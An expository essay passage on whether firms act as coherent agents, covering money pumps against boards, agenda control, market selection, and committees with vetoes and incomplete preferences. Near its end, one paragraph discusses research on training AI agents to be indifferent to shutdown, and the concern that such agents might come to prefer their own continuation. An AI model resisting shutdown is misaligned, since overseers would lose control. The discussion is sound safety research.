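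Krüger and colleagues measured each division's risk by how strongly the value of its assets moves with the stock market, and compared it with the risk of the whole company. Divisions that were riskier than their company invested more, as one would expect if managers used a single discount rate for every division. The same mistake should lead a safe company to pay too much for a risky one. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that buyers lost an average of about 0.7% of their market value in such acquisitions, or $70 million for a company worth $10 billion.

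At any given time, a conglomerate that uses one discount rate for every project behaves like a single agent that ignores differences in risk. But its rate depends on which businesses it owns. If it bought a second oil explorer, its average cost of capital would rise, and it might cancel a network project it had approved a month earlier, even though nothing about the project had changed.

Other companies apply different standards at different levels. The American economist Richard Thaler describes asking 23 executives of a print-media company, each of whom ran a separate division, whether they would make an investment that was equally likely to earn their division $2 million or lose it $1 million. Three said yes, but the chief executive wanted the company to make all 23 investments.

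The chief executive had good reason to want all 23 investments. If they are independent of each other, together they earn $11.5 million on average and have less than a 5% chance of losing money overall. By accepting only three, the company would give up $10 million in expected profit. It would also be inconsistent if treated as a single agent. Paul Samuelson proved in 1963 that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse one such bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to must also refuse the whole series. Here the company's answer depends on whether one person decides on all the offers or 23 people decide on one each. The example is only a hypothetical classroom question, but it shows how a firm can forgo money even when everyone in it agrees on what money is worth.

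### Conflicting goals, mistakes and incentives

Neither the managers' refusals nor the conglomerate's single discount rate requires the firm to have more than one goal. Thaler attributed the refusals to incentives. A manager who gets modest credit for a gain but may lose their job over a loss is wise to refuse, and the fault lies with a boss who judges each result separately. The single discount rate looks more like a mistake, although head office might choose it deliberately to stop division heads from lobbying for lower rates.

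We can often tell the explanations apart by asking what would solve the problem. If the conglomerate has made a mistake, it should adopt separate rates once someone explains the calculation. Thaler's executives already understood the odds, but they would probably accept more investments if the chief executive promised not to punish them for reasonable bets that failed. The washing-machine company needs somebody to decide what preventing a return is worth. Until then, its managers would keep switching back and forth between inspection methods, even if they understood all the figures and wanted only to do their jobs well.

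Ethiraj and Levinthal argue that a firm would still have trouble reconciling its intermediate goals if every employee wanted to maximise profit and had the same information, because an action that increases sales may reduce customer satisfaction. In their example, a salesperson meets a customer who would be better served by a new product in six months. The salesperson can sell the existing product now and risk disappointing the customer, or wait and risk losing them to a competitor. Even a salesperson who cares only about the company's profit needs to know how the company values a sale today against a satisfied customer later.

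Real cases are often harder to classify. An airline whose safety slips when profits are close to target might have inattentive managers, badly designed bonuses or both. Records of what companies did are rarely enough to separate these causes.

### Groups in the laboratory

Small groups in experiments generally make better decisions than individuals, which suggests that group decisions aren't inconsistent just because several people make them. *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) reviews experiments, mostly in laboratories, that compare groups with individuals, and concludes that groups are more likely to choose as standard game theory predicts.

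In a 1998 experiment, Gary Bornstein and Ilan Yaniv had groups and individuals play the ultimatum game. One side proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it rejects, neither side gets anything. Players who care only about money should accept any offer above zero, so the proposer should offer very little. Groups came closer to this than individuals did, offering less and accepting smaller offers.

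But people can choose consistently without being selfish. Someone who offers half the money may have a utility function that gives some weight to fairness. In a more relevant experiment, published in 2010, Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin asked people whether a woman was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People who could discuss the question in pairs or threes made this mistake less often.

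This makes it hard to argue that a firm must be less coherent than a person just because it has many members. Discussion can remove errors, especially when a problem has a right answer that one member can explain to the others. But the members of a laboratory group usually earn the same amount from the group's decision, so they have little to disagree about except how to earn more. They are much more like the partners in the investment fund, who all want the highest return, than like Nora and Otto, who want different kinds of brewery, or a quality manager and a production manager with separate targets.

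Companies also differ from these groups in structure. A laboratory group typically makes one decision together, whereas Charness and Sutter, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals* (2012), describe firms as "often interacting and overlapping groups". Each department in the washing-machine company could discuss its own goal well and reach a consistent view of it, and the company would still pay for the same retraining repeatedly.

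## How a firm could be money-pumped and what protects it

The washing-machine company keeps paying for the same retraining even though nobody is trying to take its money. In a money pump, an outsider arranges the repeated switching and collects a fee each time. The three directors who vote on expansion plans A, B and C are an obvious target because majorities of them prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

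Suppose each plan means leasing a factory site in a different city, and one property company owns all three sites. The firm holds the lease for plan A, and the property company charges $1 million to swap one lease for another. The table shows, in millions of dollars, how much more each director thinks each plan is worth than their least favorite.

| Director | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
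| Finance | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Operations | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Sales | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The property company makes three offers:

1. It offers to exchange A for C. Operations and sales each see a gain of $5 million for a fee of $1 million, so they outvote finance.
2. It offers to exchange C for B. Finance and operations outvote sales.
3. It offers to exchange B for A. Finance and sales outvote operations.

The firm now holds plan A again and has $3 million less. All three directors would rather have refused every offer, yet each voted for two. If the board had added up the directors' figures instead of voting, it would have refused them all, because every plan has the same total of $15 million.

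This pump works only if a majority decides each offer, the directors treat every offer as the last, the property company chooses which exchanges come to a vote and in what order, and the fee is smaller than the gain that each member of the majority expects. The last condition often fails in practice. If moving to another site also costs the firm $5 million in wasted building work, no majority will approve any exchange. The property company must also control something that the firm needs in order to switch. Most outsiders don't, so they can't charge the firm for switching.

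### Directors who look ahead

If a refusal ends the offers, directors who know which offers are coming can reason backwards, as the academic could. Operations and sales would rather keep C than end up with plan A and $3 million less, so the board pays once, for C, and refuses the next offer. The finance director is unhappy, but a majority of the directors wanted C.

A more persistent outsider can still exploit them. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, describe an exploiter who repeats any offer that the victim refuses, up to a total of three offers. Whichever plan the board holds at the last offer, a majority will want to exchange it. The final result therefore depends on how many of the first two offers the board accepts:

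- If it accepts both, it ends with A and has spent $3 million.
- If it accepts one, it ends with B and has spent $2 million.
- If it accepts neither, it ends with C and has spent $1 million.

Finance and sales prefer the first result to the second, and finance and operations prefer the second to the third. A majority always favors accepting, so the board makes all three exchanges even though every director foresaw the outcome.

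Gustafsson and Rabinowicz find a weakness in this version. The directors have to predict how the board would vote after a refusal, even though their own reasoning implies that the board would never refuse. If it did refuse, the directors might well stop trusting their predictions. The dean's second scheme, in which the academic paid at the start to keep contract A, avoids this problem because each choice that is rational by this reasoning ends the sequence.

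Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also show that this scheme can extract any amount of money from someone whose preferences stay the same no matter how much they have paid. The property company could announce a sequence of 30 offers that stops when the board accepts one. The first offer is to keep A for $30 million, the second is B for $29 million, the third is C for $28 million, the fourth is A for $27 million, and so on down to C for $1 million. If the board refuses every offer, it keeps A without paying anything.

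At the last offer, operations and sales would pay $1 million for C. One step earlier, finance and operations would rather have B for $2 million than C for $1 million, and one step before that, finance and sales would rather have A for $3 million than B for $2 million. These majorities repeat back to the first offer, where finance and sales vote to spend $30 million on a plan the firm already has, even though no director thinks any plan is worth over $10 million more than another.

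The directors could agree beforehand to refuse every offer. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects it as a defence of cyclic preferences. Gustafsson assumes that what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what can still happen, not on earlier plans or options that are no longer available. Whether or not that assumption is right for a person, a company can make its past decisions binding by writing the agreement into its rules or signing a contract that makes breaking it expensive.

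### Power over the agenda

The property company could exploit the board only because it chose the order of the votes. This power grows when the options differ in more than one respect, such as a factory's size and its distance from a port. The usual source for this result is McKelvey (1976), *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, which explains that unless some option can survive a majority vote against every other, all the options belong to a single cycle.

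*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to a wide range of preferences. If each voter's utility function is continuous and no two voters have matching preferences near any option, a chain of majority votes generally connects almost any two options. Whoever sets the agenda can then lead the group nearly anywhere, even to an option that every member likes less than another available one.

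For example, three directors might each care only about their own department's budget, which is now $10 million. The chair proposes three changes in turn (amounts are in millions of dollars).

| Proposal | Finance | Operations | Sales | Total | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present budget | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | |
| First | 12 | 12 | 0 | 24 | Finance, operations |
| Second | 13 | 0 | 1 | 14 | Finance, sales |
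| Third | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Operations, sales |

After three votes, every department is worse off than it was at the start. If the unspent money went to the chair's own projects, the chair would gain $27 million. The directors have lost as surely as they would have in a cycle, even though the firm hasn't returned to its starting point.

The directors here vote without looking ahead, and each considers only one department. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller find that an agenda setter has much less freedom in many other cases. They use a geometrical device called the yolk. If we mark each voter's favourite option on a map, the yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every line with no more than half of the favourites on either side.

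For example, three directors might want a warehouse in three different towns, each 6 miles from the other two, and judge any other site by its distance from their favourite. The yolk is the circle that just fits inside the triangle of towns, and it is about 3.5 miles wide. A single majority vote can move the warehouse further from the circle's centre by at most that width. An agenda setter who wanted it 100 miles away would need at least 29 successive votes, and one vote could bring it back. Feld and colleagues conclude that plausible agendas will probably lead to results near the centre.

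Another protection is to vote on one feature at a time, which Shepsle (1979) considered in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* as a response to McKelvey. Suppose one director wants $2 million for advertising and $8 million for research, a second wants $5 million and $2 million, and a third wants $8 million and $5 million. Separate votes settle on the middle figure for each budget, which is $5 million for both. In a joint vote, the first and third directors would both prefer $5.5 million for advertising and $6 million for research, because that package is closer to what each wants, and the cycling could then begin. If each motion may deal with only one budget, nobody can propose that package.

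In most companies, an outsider can't put motions to the board without help from inside, because the chair or the chief executive usually decides what the board discusses. An executive who wants a particular result is better placed to use McKelvey's theorem than a property company is.

### Rules that stop the loop

A firm can avoid the board's problem by letting its chief executive decide, because anyone with a consistent ranking of the three plans will refuse at least one of the property company's exchanges. But the problem can return when the chief executive changes. If the operations director takes over and moves the firm to B, a successor from sales moves it to C, and a successor from finance moves it back to A, the firm pays the same three fees over perhaps fifteen years.

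Limits on reopening decisions also help. A rule against returning to a plan that the board has dropped would prevent the third exchange. Directors who vote without looking ahead would still pay $2 million and end up with B, which a majority likes less than A. But directors who know the rule and look ahead would see that accepting C leads to B. Finance and sales would rather keep A than pay $2 million for B, so they would refuse the first offer.

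That rule wouldn't stop the scheme with 30 offers, because there the board pays at once and never drops plan A. A stricter rule that froze every plan for a year would stop it. Finance and sales agree to pay only because they expect the board to abandon A otherwise, and the freeze removes that danger. But the freeze would also force the firm to keep plan A if a flood made the site useless, unless the rule made an exception for new information. Directors might then disagree about what counts as new.

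A higher approval threshold can block loops because no director with a consistent ranking can support every switch in a loop. In a loop of three plans, each director supports at most two switches, so at least one switch gets no more than two thirds of the votes. A 75% threshold therefore blocks every loop of three plans, but some longer loops can still pass. With five plans and five directors, each switch could have 80% support if a different director opposed each one. Only requiring unanimity blocks loops of every length, and it also makes useful changes harder.

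A budget limits the loss but doesn't remove the loop. If the board can spend only $2 million a year on changing leases, the property company collects two fees and then has to wait until the next financial year to collect more. Head office could also protect the washing-machine company by capping what its managers spend on retraining, although this wouldn't settle which inspection method to use.

Legal duties are less useful against this scheme. Directors generally owe their company loyalty and care, so one who took a bribe from the property company would be in serious trouble. But two directors honestly support each exchange because they think the new plan is worth more than the fee. No single vote looks unreasonable, so a critic would have to object to the whole series. The directors have the best reason to object, since after one full round they all agree it wasted money.

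### How firms lose money to outsiders

Ordinary business losses rarely have this circular form. Some arise because a company's divisions don't tell each other what they pay. If one division pays a supplier $1,000 a tonne for steel and another pays the same supplier $900, and each buys 10,000 tonnes, the company spends $1 million more than if both had paid the lower price.

A dealer could come closer to a money pump by buying used forklifts from the company's northern plant for $8,000 each and selling them to its southern plant for $12,000. The company would own the same forklifts and have $4,000 less for each one. But the trade would end once all the forklifts were in the south. To keep it going, the dealer would need the northern plant to buy them back for more than the southern plant would accept.

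Other losses come from ignorance. An investor might pay $80 million for a company after discovering that its land alone is worth $120 million. The sellers have made a bad bargain, but their preferences may be consistent. Gustafsson requires the victim of a money pump to know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing to someone who knows more isn't a sign of irrationality. Most hard bargains in business don't meet this condition, so they aren't money pumps.

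When the conglomerates mistakenly overpaid for riskier companies, the sellers presumably gained. But these purchases were not money pumps, because each buyer got a new business, while the victim of a money pump ends up with what it already had. Likewise, an airline that replaces its aircraft after an accident gets a different fleet for its money.

None of these is a true money pump, and the dean who exploited the academic was fictional. A firm could still have been pumped without anyone noticing, because its accounts would probably record the fees as ordinary expenses. Outsiders would also find a pump hard to recognise, since even the retailer's own shareholders and purchasing manager disagreed about whether its changes of supplier were a waste.

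### Takeovers

If a firm did lose money in this way, someone might buy it and stop the losses. The American legal scholar Henry Manne made this takeover argument in a 1965 article on what he called the market for corporate control, but Grossman and Stiglitz declined to accept it as a general account of firms. FEE, an American free-market foundation, summarises Manne as saying that managers have less freedom to pursue their own goals as long as that market is active.

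The argument assumes that share prices closely follow the quality of management, and it works only for large losses. To buy a company worth $500 million, a bidder might have to offer 20% above the market price, or $100 million extra. At a discount rate of 10%, stopping a loss of $10 million a year is worth $100 million. The property company could therefore go through its three-fee pump three times a year, losing $9 million, without making a takeover worthwhile.

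The bidder has other costs as well, including contests for shareholders' votes and the loss of know-how when the current managers leave (Dutta and Radner, 1999, *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*). Dutta and Radner think the threat of a takeover may restrain managers who hoard assets without stopping them entirely. In practice, takeovers may be even less effective. *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a review for lawyers, finds that the evidence suggests hostile takeovers bring no meaningful benefits as a way to discipline managers who perform badly.

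### Does competition remove exploitable firms?

A firm that wastes money may also lose out to rivals that don't. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the American economist Armen Alchian (1950) argued that a firm needs positive profits to survive, and that these go to firms that do better than their actual competitors. The survivors therefore need not be the best possible decision-makers. A company that would earn $20 million a year without the property company's fees still earns $17 million after paying them once a year. It is in danger only if its rivals are efficient enough to compete away that remaining profit.

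Firms can also survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A company's long life is therefore weak evidence that it makes good decisions, unless we know how many similar companies started and what risks they took.

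Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). In passages that Dutta and Radner quote, he argued that a business prospers and gains resources when its behaviour is consistent with maximising its returns, whatever actually determines that behaviour. Otherwise it tends to lose resources and can survive only if outsiders keep adding more. On this view, economists may assume that firms maximise profit, because those that don't tend to disappear. If Friedman is right, a firm that pays the property company for nothing should be among the first to disappear.

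Dutta and Radner tested this argument with a mathematical model and got the opposite result. Each firm in their model has a cash reserve, which rises and falls with its uncertain earnings and shrinks when it pays its owners. The firm fails if the reserve runs out. They define profit as the expected total of all future payments to the owners, with later payments discounted.

A firm that maximises profit in this sense pays out any reserve above a certain level, because beyond that level another dollar in reserve is worth less than a dollar paid out. A run of losses eventually uses up the limited reserve, so the firm is certain to fail, and the expected time until it fails is finite.

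A more cautious firm may last for ever. If it earns m a year on average, pays out a smaller fixed amount w, and starts with a reserve of y, its chance of never failing is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s),

where s is the variance of its yearly earnings. Take a firm that earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $10 million, pays out $5 million and starts with $20 million. It has an 86% chance of surviving for ever. If the property company takes another $3 million from it every year, its chance falls to 55%. The exploited firm is worse off than before, but it can still outlast a profit maximiser, whose chance is zero. Only if the property company took $5 million or more a year would the cautious firm be certain to fail.

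Cautious firms still have to attract investors, and Dutta and Radner show that they can if firms differ enough in productivity. If investors require a return of 8% and a firm could earn them 12%, its founder can pursue something other than profit and still attract them. Over time, firms that can last for ever accumulate while profit maximisers fail, so the maximisers' share of surviving firms falls towards zero.

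This could take a long time. If ten profit maximisers start up each year and last 20 years on average, there will be about 200 of them at any time. If one firm that will never fail also starts up each year, it will take 200 years for there to be as many of those firms.

The result also depends on assuming that every project carries some risk, that extra capital brings diminishing returns, and that raising new money after heavy losses is costly or impossible. If anyone could copy the most productive firm immediately and without limit, investors would fund only profit maximisers. Other models support Friedman. In one that Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter described in 1982, prices are fixed and all firms have the same technology. Profit maximisers' retained earnings grow fastest, and those firms eventually dominate.

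Where Dutta and Radner's result holds, it undermines the claim that competition leaves only profit maximisers, but it doesn't show that the surviving firms are incoherent or lack utility functions. Dutta and Radner stress that firms which don't maximise profit may well maximise something else, such as their chance of survival.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied the related question of whether markets favour consumers with accurate beliefs. They found that markets do if they are complete, so that people can trade claims on every contingency, and if everyone is equally patient. Whether a consumer survives in the long run then depends only on beliefs and discount factors, not on other tastes such as caution about risk.

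A trader with more accurate beliefs can gain wealth relative to one with less accurate beliefs. Suppose two equally patient traders bet every day on whether it will rain, and each divides their money between rain and no rain in proportion to the probabilities they believe. The true chance of rain is 50%. One trader knows this, and the other thinks it is 70%. After one wet day and one dry day, the second trader's wealth relative to the first's has been multiplied by (0.7 ÷ 0.5) × (0.3 ÷ 0.5) = 0.84. After ten such pairs of days, it has fallen to about 17% of its original level. Critch's machine uses the same arithmetic to shift influence towards the owner who forecasts better.

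In a later paper, Blume and Easley showed that a trader can meet the conditions they had found necessary for survival and still disappear. They also found, in the 2006 paper, that when markets are incomplete, as they were for the rancher and the hotelier, other tastes can affect who survives, and selection for accurate beliefs can fail. In either case, the consumers in the model are expected-utility maximisers, whose preferences are already consistent, so the results provide no evidence that markets eliminate agents with circular preferences.

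## Firms whose members can veto changes

Competition may not weed out firms with circular preferences, but a firm can eliminate its own by requiring unanimous consent for any change. The board with the three factory sites would then keep whichever plan it started with, because each plan is the favourite of some director, who would veto a switch to another.

The board's preferences between plans A and B are incomplete, not cyclic. It refuses to swap either plan for the other, but it doesn't value them equally. If it did, an extra dollar would be enough to make it switch. Finance and sales each think B is worth $5 million less than A, so the board would move from A to B only if someone paid the firm more than $5 million. Operations thinks A is worth $10 million less than B, so the board would move from B to A only for more than $10 million. For smaller payments, it keeps whichever plan it has.

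### A committee that nobody can pump

John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, based a general theory on groups of this kind in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He was answering a common argument that any system outsiders can't exploit must behave as if it maximises a utility function. His counterexample is a committee that orders pizza and changes its order only by unanimous consent. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. The committee will trade plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for both, but never one topping for the other. No series of trades it accepts can lead back to a pizza it gave up, yet no utility function over pizzas describes its behaviour. Assigning the two toppings equal utility would imply that it was willing to switch between them.

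Wentworth argued that a committee with vetoes can reproduce any preferences over finitely many options, as long as they contain no cycles. He counts B as preferred to A whenever a chain of acceptable changes leads from A to B. Each member then contributes a complete ranking, and the group prefers B to A exactly when all the rankings put B higher. The pizza committee needs two rankings, from worst to best:

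- cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both
- cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, both

The rankings disagree only about pepperoni and mushroom, so that is the only pair the group leaves unranked. A single ranking would have to place one above the other. Mathematicians call the smallest number of rankings needed to represent the group's preferences the order dimension, and here it is two. With three toppings and an agent who agrees only to add toppings, never to exchange them, it is three. With infinitely many options, it can be infinite.

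Wentworth calls the members subagents, and they needn't be people. To an outsider, a sole owner who always prefers to keep whichever office she has looks like two partners with vetoes. The outsider may therefore be able to tell from a firm's behaviour that its preferences are incomplete, but not whether several people inside it disagree.

Economists had reached a similar representation long before. In 1962 Robert Aumann dropped Completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and showed that a single utility function could still agree with every preference the agent has. But such a function also orders the pairs that the agent leaves unranked. It might number pepperoni 1 and mushroom 2, or the other way round, and neither order would reflect a preference. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this with a set of utility functions. An agent finds one lottery at least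 as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. Each function is like a committee member with a veto. Their theorem covers gambles with known odds, while Wentworth's argument covers only outcomes that are certain.

Sets of utility functions remain the standard way to represent incomplete preferences, according to *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025), but they take a lot of computation. The paper instead gives each option a rank. Options that no other option beats get rank 0. Once those are set aside, options that no remaining option beats get rank 1, and so on. The pizza with both toppings gets 0, each single topping gets 1, and plain cheese gets 2. Ranks are easier to calculate, but they don't distinguish options the agent considers equal from options it can't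 compare.

Real decision-makers may not fit the committee model. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports an experiment on choice under uncertainty in which signs of incomplete and intransitive preferences appeared together. Models with several utility functions allow incomplete preferences but not intransitive ones. According to the paper, a theory that allows both is possible in principle, but nobody has yet tested one against data.

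### A market whose wealth changes hands

Wentworth's most ambitious example is a financial market. Markets are very hard to exploit, yet economists have found that a market generally has no representative agent, a single imagined decision-maker whose choices match the whole group's. He attributes this to how wealth is divided among the traders, which prices don't reveal.

Suppose a market has two traders, and wheat and oil each cost $1 a unit. Gwen keeps three quarters of her wealth in wheat and the rest in oil, and Hal does the reverse. The table shows their combined holdings if they have $1,000 between them.

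| Gwen's wealth | Hal's wealth | Wheat held | Oil held |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | $200 | 650 | 350 |
| $200 | $800 | 350 | 650 |

Which row applies may depend on who won an old bet about the weather. An outsider who sees only prices and total wealth will see the market choose differently in what look like identical circumstances, so no single utility function over wheat and oil explains its choices. Adding each trader's wealth to the description removes the apparent inconsistency. But the market doesn't rank the two rows against each other, because neither Gwen nor Hal will agree to give the other $600. The farm that switched planting plans when the rancher's shareholding fell is a small example of the same thing.

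### What the veto costs

A committee that can't be money-pumped can still miss a gain that all its members want. Suppose two architects, Petra and Joel, share an office in the city centre. Petra likes it there and Joel would rather be by the river, so as a firm they rank neither location higher. Their landlord announces that they can swap the office for one by the river and, if they do, can later swap back and find the old office refitted at the landlord's expense. Petra vetoes the first swap, so they stay in the old office as it is. Both would have preferred it refitted, so they have followed a dominated strategy.

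Looking ahead doesn't solve the problem. Once the firm is by the river, Joel will veto the move back unless he cares more about the refit than the location. Petra can foresee this, so she is right to refuse unless Joel first makes a promise he can't break.

Wentworth wrote in 2019 that an agent with incomplete preferences need not follow a dominated strategy. Nate Soares, another researcher, later persuaded Wentworth that this was wrong, and Wentworth and David Lorell withdrew the claim in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They argue that members with vetoes have a reason to sign contracts that complete the group's preferences.

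Their example is again a pizza, which John and David now have to share. They get three chances to trade it for one with a randomly chosen topping, and either can veto a trade. The first two columns below show the utilities that Wentworth and Lorell assign. The other columns show the chance of ending up with each topping in a worked illustration, which assumes that the pair start with cheese and that every offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings.

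| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | No contract | Plain contract | Randomised contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 10.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 23.2% | 29.6% | 28.0% |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 16.8% | 15.2% | 16.8% |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% |

Both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they don't rank anchovy against either. No utility function can represent this, because it would have to give anchovy the same number as both pepperoni and mushroom, while giving pepperoni a higher number than mushroom.

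Under the plain contract, John promises never to veto a trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises never to veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now have a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. In the illustration, David's expected utility rises from 3.024 to 3.056 and John's from 3.024 to 3.104.

David could lose if chances to trade anchovy for pepperoni came up often and chances to trade mushroom for anchovy rarely did, because he would give up a lot of anchovy and get very little in return. Wentworth and Lorell therefore choose at random, at signing, which promises take effect. They set the odds so that the group ends up with anchovy exactly as often as before. In the illustration, John's promise always takes effect and David's takes effect with probability 7/9. The only change is that 4.8 percentage points move from mushroom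 to pepperoni, and each man's expected utility rises to 3.072.

Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any group that prefers B to A but does not rank a third option, C, against either. As long as three such options exist, a suitable contract can shift some probability from A to B without changing the probability of C. Once no such trio remains, a utility function can describe the group by giving equal values to the two options in each remaining unranked pair. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only a utility maximiser has no reason to sign another contract. They present this as an intuitive argument that still needs a rigorous version.

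The contract's timing matters more than their presentation suggests. If John and David already have an anchovy pizza when they start to negotiate, John has nothing to offer. David can veto any return to mushroom, so John's promise would never apply, while David's promise would require him to give up anchovy. The contract appeals to both only while neither knows who will want to keep the existing pizza. Petra is in David's position, because the firm already has the office she likes.

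Randomised contracts also raise a dispute about rational choice. On any particular evening, the contract might give John and David anchovy instead of mushroom, or pepperoni instead of anchovy, and as a group they don't rank the two toppings in either case. The contract improves their overall chances without ever replacing an outcome with one that the group prefers. On one view, an agent may turn down such an improvement, because doing so is certain not to produce an outcome it likes less. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, by Tomi Francis and Johan Gustafsson, argues that rationality instead requires preferring the better chances. The dispute matters less for John and David than for a single person who can't compare anchovy with mushroom, because John and David each have a complete ranking and can compare expected utilities.

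Wentworth and Lorell list several gaps in the argument:

- John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, although someone who expects many offers of sausage for mushroom should sometimes accept mushroom as a step towards it.
- The value of such a step changes as time runs out or as news arrives, so the contract would have to lay down a policy for every situation instead of one fixed ranking.
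- People with different beliefs about future offers may not find any odds that suit them both, although their disagreement also opens the way to bets and insurance.
- Bargaining may break down before they agree on how to share the gains.

Some of these gaps are smaller than they look. If members don't look ahead, a designer could do it for them, as when a founder writes a firm's rules for managers who will follow them mechanically. A process of selection could have the same effect. Different beliefs are a harder problem for companies. The brewery's owners, for example, wanted the same contract for opposite reasons.

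### Choosing well without a ranking

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that its argument covers only one way to act on incomplete preferences. Under this rule, which he calls a myopic veto rule, the agent refuses any trade that is worse according to any of its utility functions, without considering what the trade could lead to. Other rules avoid dominated strategies and leave the preferences incomplete.

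Mira is the sole owner of a design studio and ranks neither the city centre nor the riverside higher. If she picked carelessly, she might swap her central office for one by the river, then swap that for a central office identical to the first but without parking. Thornley's rule is never to choose an option worse than one already turned down. Mira gave up the central office with parking, so she refuses the one without it and stays by the river, without having to decide which location is better.

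The rule never forces her to act against her preferences if they are transitive and she knows which offers are coming and plans ahead. It could do so only if every option left to her were worse than the office she gave up, and she would have foreseen that and kept the office.

Gustafsson's case for Completeness, in his book on money pumps, rests on the principle that only what can still happen should affect a choice. Once Mira is by the river, she can no longer choose the office with parking. She doesn't rank the office without parking below the one she has, so in his view it can't be irrational for her to take it. Since the two swaps together leave her worse off, he concludes that the first must be the mistake. From this he derives a requirement of caution, and then constructs a series of offers in which that requirement and her incomplete preferences force her into a loss.

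A company could make Thornley's rule binding, just as it could bind itself to refuse every offer, and its minutes would record what it had turned down. Gustafsson could still call following the rule irrational, but a firm that followed it would be safe from the money pump. He and Thornley disagree about which choices are rational, and that doesn't determine what firms do.

Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned this kind of reply into a set of theorems. He started from a rule that Richard Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* for agents who don't rank everything. An agent following this rule discards any option that is worse than another, and then any option that it counts as exactly equal to a discarded one. Petersen's version applies the rule to whole plans and gives the agent a memory. At each point,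 the agent follows a plan that is still acceptable and that no other plan beat at an earlier stage.

He proved that this agent never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. The result also holds under uncertainty, but if the agent merely picks its favourite plan afresh at each step, the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that also predicts its own later choices doesn't need this condition.

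Petersen then asked whether repeated choices would gradually complete the agent's preferences. If no new options appear, they don't. If unforeseen options do appear, the agent may have to favour one unranked option over another, but only to a limited extent. Suppose Mira ranks offices within each of three districts but never across districts. However many offers she receives, there will always be at least three offices she can only choose among arbitrarily. Petersen notes that his argument is conceptual rather than formal when the agent knows all the coming choices, and that he hasn't covered unforeseen options combined with chance events.

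Wentworth objected in the discussion that such an agent makes an arbitrary choice at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences. If Mira tosses a coin, signs a ten-year lease by the river and arranges her business around it, her conduct for those ten years will fit a preference for the river. Petersen answered that her preferences haven't changed, because she might choose the centre if she faced the same decision again. Both points are sound. Treating the studio as preferring the river can predict its conduct during the lease, but not where it will move afterwards.

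The replies have a more serious limitation for partnerships. Under Petersen's rule, an agent can't stay in the shabby central office when a refitted one is available, but it can move to the river and remain there. Mira wouldn't mind that move, but Petra would veto it. Petersen distinguishes a group made up of subagents from a single agent with incomplete preferences. Thornley's and Petersen's rules therefore work for a sole owner or a chief executive who can't compare two options. They don't work for partners who can each compare the options but disagree, so those partners still need a contract.

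Most recent work on the subject concerns artificial agents that people can switch off. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training AI agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that they have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one. He proves that, with some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths. A comparable manager would run a joint venture as well as possible for however long it lasted, and spend nothing to prolong it or end it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues that safe AI systems must be able to handle incomplete preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that, unless somebody finds a way around their argument, an agent of Thornley's kind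 might have a reason to complete its preferences and so lose the feature that made it safe.

### Which firms work this way?

Partnerships come closest to Wentworth's committee. Unless the partners have agreed otherwise, Britain's Partnership Act 1890 lets a majority settle ordinary matters but requires unanimous consent to change the nature of the business or admit a new partner. Joint ventures with two equal owners are similar, since neither can outvote the other. Venture capital investors in a young company commonly negotiate a veto over selling it or issuing new shares that would rank ahead of theirs. The board of a large listed company usually decides by majority, so it fits the model poorly.

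Even in a partnership, the veto tends to cover only major changes. The firm's preferences about the nature of its business may be incomplete while its majority votes on smaller matters still cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

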